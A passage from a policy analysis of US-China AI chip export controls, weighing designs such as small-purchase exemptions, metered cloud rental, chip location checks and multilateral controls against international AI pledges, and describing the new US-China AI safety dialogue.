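None of these governments says it is choosing a side. Airlangga Hartarto, the Indonesian minister who signed in Shanghai, said the new body was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. Singapore's government told parliament in September that it would consider China's invitation alongside its other international engagements, and that the South-East Asian countries had no common position on either group (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)). Seven ASEAN members have now joined the Chinese group, and two have joined the American one.

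A small country gains from dealing with both powers as long as neither makes it choose. Kazakhstan announced in November 2025 that it would buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. It gave up little by joining the Shanghai organisation eight months later, because that organisation does not ask its members to avoid American hardware. If the United States made chip licences conditional on leaving the organisation, some members would probably leave.

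### Would China have separated anyway?

China wanted to rely less on foreign technology long before the first chip controls. In 2006 the government adopted a national science plan to cut the country's dependence on imported technology. In 2014 it created a fund of about $20 billion to invest in chip companies. The government's "Made in China 2025" plan, released in 2015, aimed for Chinese producers to supply 70% of the country's core components and materials within a decade. Huawei announced its Ascend line of AI chips in October 2018, seven months before BIS put the company on the Entity List. According to The Wall Street Journal, a confidential order issued in September 2022, a month before the first broad chip controls, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027.

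So China's desire for self-sufficiency can be explained without American controls. But before the controls, the country was still far from achieving it. Factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only 16.7% of the chips the country used in 2021, by value, and Chinese-owned companies made 6.6%, according to the research company IC Insights. In AI the policy had achieved even less, since Chinese developers still relied mainly on Nvidia. Chinese internet companies could have bought Ascend chips but mostly didn't, because Nvidia's were better and the companies' engineers already knew CUDA.

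The controls gave Huawei customers it had not been able to win. Once Washington could cut off their supply, companies had good reason to pay engineers to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, even while Nvidia's were still on sale. This is the main argument of the Americans who want to keep selling, and it fits the timing fairly well. But some of the fear of being cut off is older than 2022. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and nearly put it out of business. Chinese officials often describe that as the moment they realised how exposed the country was. American restrictions therefore also helped strengthen China's self-reliance policy, which is offered as the alternative explanation for Huawei's gains.

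Since 2025 the separation has continued partly by Beijing's choice. Chinese officials held up most imports of the H200 after Washington licensed it, so the American controls alone don't explain the separation. Lifting the remaining controls would probably slow the division of chips and software but not reverse it, since Beijing now has a domestic industry to protect and good reason to expect Washington to change its mind again.

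The chip controls explain far less of the divide in AI models. China was already filtering foreign websites in the early 2000s, and it would hardly have let ChatGPT answer political questions even without the controls. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves to stop serving Chinese customers, although American policy surely encouraged them. The chip shortage may even have helped Chinese models spread. A developer without enough chips to serve users worldwide has less to lose by giving away its model's weights and letting others supply the hardware.

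Cause and effect are harder to separate for the two international groups. China published its first set of principles the day after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, and it presents the Shanghai organisation as the answer to exclusive clubs. Pax Silica is partly a response to China's own restrictions on rare earths, which had stopped production lines in several member countries a few months before it launched.

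## Which designs would let a pledge and a control stand together?

BIS could do a lot to help university researchers and buyers in countries like Malaysia without giving up the main purpose of the chip controls. Satisfying China would be much harder, because China wants its companies to have equal access to large amounts of compute, and the controls exist to prevent that.

A good design has to fit the wording of the pledges, especially the passages in the 2024 UN resolutions on non-discriminatory business and on compute for developing countries. It also still has to make it hard for Chinese developers to train leading models on American chips.

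### Exempting small purchases

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule exempted up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year. This exemption fit the American resolution's language on compute for developing countries, but buyers headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country could not use it.

The usual American objection to exemptions is that smugglers can use them. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Trump administration was considering cutting the limit on this one to about 500 H100s. To buy the equivalent of what Tencent's contract in Japan provides, about 34,000 H100s, in a year, a smuggler would need 20 front companies under the Biden limit, 68 under a limit of 500 chips, and more than 530 under a limit of 64. A university is harder to fake than a trading company, so smugglers would probably get fewer chips through an exemption for universities alone.

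Extending the exemption to universities in China would be riskier. If a thousand of them bought 64 H100s each, they would add only about 2% to the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers can use. But if the Chinese government collected those 64,000 chips in one data centre, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine months.

### Renting to universities under supervision

Customers who rent chips through the cloud can't take them away, and the operator can cut off anyone who breaks the terms. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues proposed that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, keep records of heavy use and help enforce government rules.

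BIS could give each university project a yearly quota of arithmetic operations, such as 10²⁴. A group using 64 H100s for a year at a third of their full speed would perform about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is within that quota. A hundred projects that used their full quotas would together use a fifth of the compute that went into Grok 4. The operator could enforce the quota by counting hours of chip use, without reading anyone's code or data.

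BIS could then exempt these projects from the November rule's limit on Chinese customers, so that a large company could not use up a university group's share. Universities and data centre operators can request this exemption in comments on the rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

Supervised rental fits the UN's encouragement of research cooperation well, but it treats a university in Beijing differently from one in Tokyo unless the operator meters both. Japanese scientists might then resent being metered because of a dispute between two other countries. Cloud companies may object too. When the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that they verify foreign customers and report large training runs, industry groups complained about the burden and the likely loss of business.

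### Controlling the use instead of the customer

BIS could also ask what customers will do with the chips, whatever their nationality. It already does this when it exempts recommender systems. If Chinese and Japanese companies had to answer the same question, licensing would be about as close to "non-discriminatory" as it can get.

The answer is hard to check. BIS sends officers abroad to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be, and in China it needs the commerce ministry's cooperation. In October 2022 BIS warned that companies could end up on the Entity List if their government kept preventing these visits. The ministry became more helpful, and in August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese organisations from its list of buyers it could not verify.

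Inspections in China are possible, but they suit machine tools better than computers. The same cluster can train a shopping assistant one day and a hacking tool the next, and the company that runs it can give the army a copy of the finished model.

Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, argued in 2025 that China's army would avoid American chips because it could not rely on the supply. If so, there would be little military use to prevent, though McGuire's doubts about conditional sales apply here too. Bessent, whose concern is broader, argues in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A control on military purchases would do little to stop such models, since a civilian company could train one for ordinary commercial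 reasons.

### Expiry and review dates

Computers get faster, so a fixed limit on their speed covers more ordinary machines every year. When the United States required licenses to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, presidents dealt with this problem by raising the limit. It went from 28,000 to 85,000 million theoretical operations per second in January 2001, and to 190,000 a year later.

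BIS has kept its main threshold for AI chips at 4,800 TPP since October 2022. Bessent suggested in November 2025 that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in a year or two, once Nvidia had moved on to better ones. A year later, according to AsiaOne, he said the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence. A fixed review date would at least have required BIS to explain why the limit had not changed.

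Sullivan's argument for the largest possible lead counts against automatic relaxation. If the size of the lead matters more than the absolute speed of a chip, China should not get a better chip just because time has passed. As a compromise, each control could lapse after two years unless BIS publishes new evidence for keeping it.

This could easily become a formality. The main American export control law lapsed in August 2001 because Congress had not renewed it. President George W. Bush and his successors kept the controls going under emergency powers, which they renewed every year until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

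A control with an expiry date is just as discriminatory while it lasts, so the date does little to reconcile it with paragraph 6 of resolution 78/311. The date also needs to be fairly distant, or governments will bargain over it, as they have over the short suspensions in the trade truce.

### Checking where the chips are

Senator Tom Cotton proposed in the Chip Security Act of May 2025 that exporters equip advanced AI chips with a way to verify their location. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne had described how this could work in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024):

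1. A trusted server sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A chip in Johor could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may just be busy.

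Regular checks would suit Malaysia very well because they would show whether any chips had left the country. BIS could waive the licence for any buyer whose chips pass the checks, which would help developing countries get compute and would remove the advantage that American-owned data centres now have.

But location checks can't replace the restrictions on China itself, because they would only confirm that a chip in China is there. The checks also don't show who is renting a chip, so BIS would still need its limit on remote access.

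Both Nvidia and the Chinese government have been suspicious of location checks on chips. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that hackers could exploit any hidden access or shutdown switch in a chip. A location check requires neither, and by December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that customers could use to locate their own chips. China's internet regulator had mentioned American proposals for tracking when it summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. Beijing might therefore discourage purchases of any chip with a location check, including those Washington is willing to license.

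### Deciding together

China's 2023 initiative condemns "unilateral" measures, so controls that many countries adopt together might be easier to defend. The obvious forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The founding members agreed in 1996 that it would not target any state or group of states and would "not impede bona fide civil transactions". A chip control that met both conditions would satisfy almost any of the openness pledges.

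It is hard to see how the members would agree on a list of chips, because they decide by consensus and Russia is among them. China, the main target of the chip controls, and Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories, are not members. Even if the members did agree on a list, each government would still decide for itself which exports to approve.

In *COCOM's daughter?* (2022), Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, and Emily Weinstein instead proposed a new group of close allies. COCOM was the committee through which Western countries withheld technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. BIS moved towards their proposal in September 2024, when it exempted countries with equivalent controls from new licence requirements for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment.

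A group like this would serve the controls better than Wassenaar, because its members could stop a Dutch or Japanese supplier from replacing an American one. It would also be the kind of exclusive group that China's initiative opposes. China had taken that complaint to the UN before the chip controls began, and in December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on access to technology for peaceful purposes, despite American opposition.

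### Writing the exception into the pledge

Governments could also leave the controls as they are and state the limits on cooperation in their pledges. The United States and China have done this for science in general. In December 2024, less than two weeks after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, they extended their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years. According to the State Department, the new version covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, which the US government defines to include AI.

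That agreement shows that the two governments can renew a promise of scientific cooperation while the chip controls are in force. But they did so partly by leaving out the disputed subject, so the agreement is a poor model for an AI pledge.

A better pledge might commit governments to keep published AI research open and to let civilian researchers from any country rent a modest amount of compute. A government could restrict access to larger amounts if it named the danger, explained how the restriction would reduce it and reviewed the restriction every two years. These conditions resemble the test that the WTO panel applied to Russia. The US government could accept them without changing much, but it would have to stop treating AI leadership as a security benefit in itself.

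China objects that any such list would leave the government imposing the control to judge its own case. This is a serious weakness. Congress has exempted most BIS decisions from the usual court review, so even an American exporter has little chance of challenging one. An independent reviewer would help, but the White House is unlikely to accept one. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China probably wouldn't let foreigners judge its decision to block the Manus sale either.

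A smaller remedy is to treat delay as approval. American rules already call for most licence applications to be decided, or referred to the president, within 90 days. If a university automatically received its licence after that, officials who wanted to block a purchase would have to refuse openly and give a reason. They could no longer block it by doing nothing, though they would still be the ones judging whether their refusal was justified.

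| Design | Does it fit the pledges? | Does it still serve the controls? | Could BIS do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-purchase exemption | Yes for developing countries, if China stays excluded | Mostly, if the limit is low | Yes |
| Supervised university rental | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Control by end use | Yes | Poorly | Yes |
| Expiry and review dates | Slightly better than now | Yes, if renewal is possible | Yes |
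| Location checks | Yes for third countries | Yes, against smuggling only | It needs chipmakers' help |
| Wassenaar controls | Yes, if members keep to its principles | Only if Russia agrees | No |
| Pledge with a stated exception | Yes, by changing the pledge | Yes | No, other governments must agree |

### The AI safety channel

The United States and China have begun to cooperate on AI safety without changing the controls. They held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in September 2026, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At talks before Xi's visit to Washington, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan).

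Trump had played down what the visit would achieve. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him on 24 September saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He said China's position was the same. But by the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

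*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists this as the seventh result of the visit. The ministry calls the technology "AI" throughout, while the White House calls it "super intelligence".

Much of the arrangement is still undefined. Stan points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

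These details will determine whether anyone uses it. Suppose an American model finds a serious flaw in software that both countries' banks depend on. A warning would let China repair its systems, but it would also reveal what the American model can do and disclose a flaw that an intelligence agency might want to keep secret. Without an agreed definition of an incident, each government can decide that such a case doesn't count.

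Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether they have done so.

### "Minimum guardrails"

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored at least "minimum guardrails" on AI. But they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

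Bessent was more specific a day later, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne). These phrases set different limits, since a drone that chooses its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Bessent did not explain how either side would check what the other's army does.

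The agreement still goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both US presidents reached their agreements with Xi while chip controls were in force, and Bessent said the new one had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said that Chinese remote access to advanced chips "has been curtailed".

### From warnings to joint research

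China has not made any of this conditional on getting chips. Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the remote-access rule. Beijing has been less patient in other disputes. In July 2024, it suspended arms-control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

China may be continuing the AI talks because it takes the dangers of AI seriously, or because it does not want to endanger the trade truce. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because the AI dialogue began within the trade talks. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore interrupt the AI talks, even if neither side had changed its mind about AI.

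Warnings are also among the easiest things for rivals to share, since each side gains if the other avoids an accident. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Other analysts in the article think modest steps are possible.

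The channel therefore shows that officials can cooperate on safety under the chip controls. That is useful, but it is little evidence that scientists can do the same, since the channel does not provide researchers with visas, co-authors or places in laboratories.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be better evidence. Researchers in both countries could run the same safety tests on the same models and publish the results. The tests would take far less compute than developing the models did, and American export law would not restrict the published work.

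Access to models would be a bigger obstacle than access to chips. American testers can download Chinese open-weight models, and the US government's AI testing centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Chinese testers cannot download the best American models or buy access to them from OpenAI or Anthropic. For an equal exchange, the US government would have to persuade American companies to let Chinese researchers test models that the companies refuse to sell them access to.
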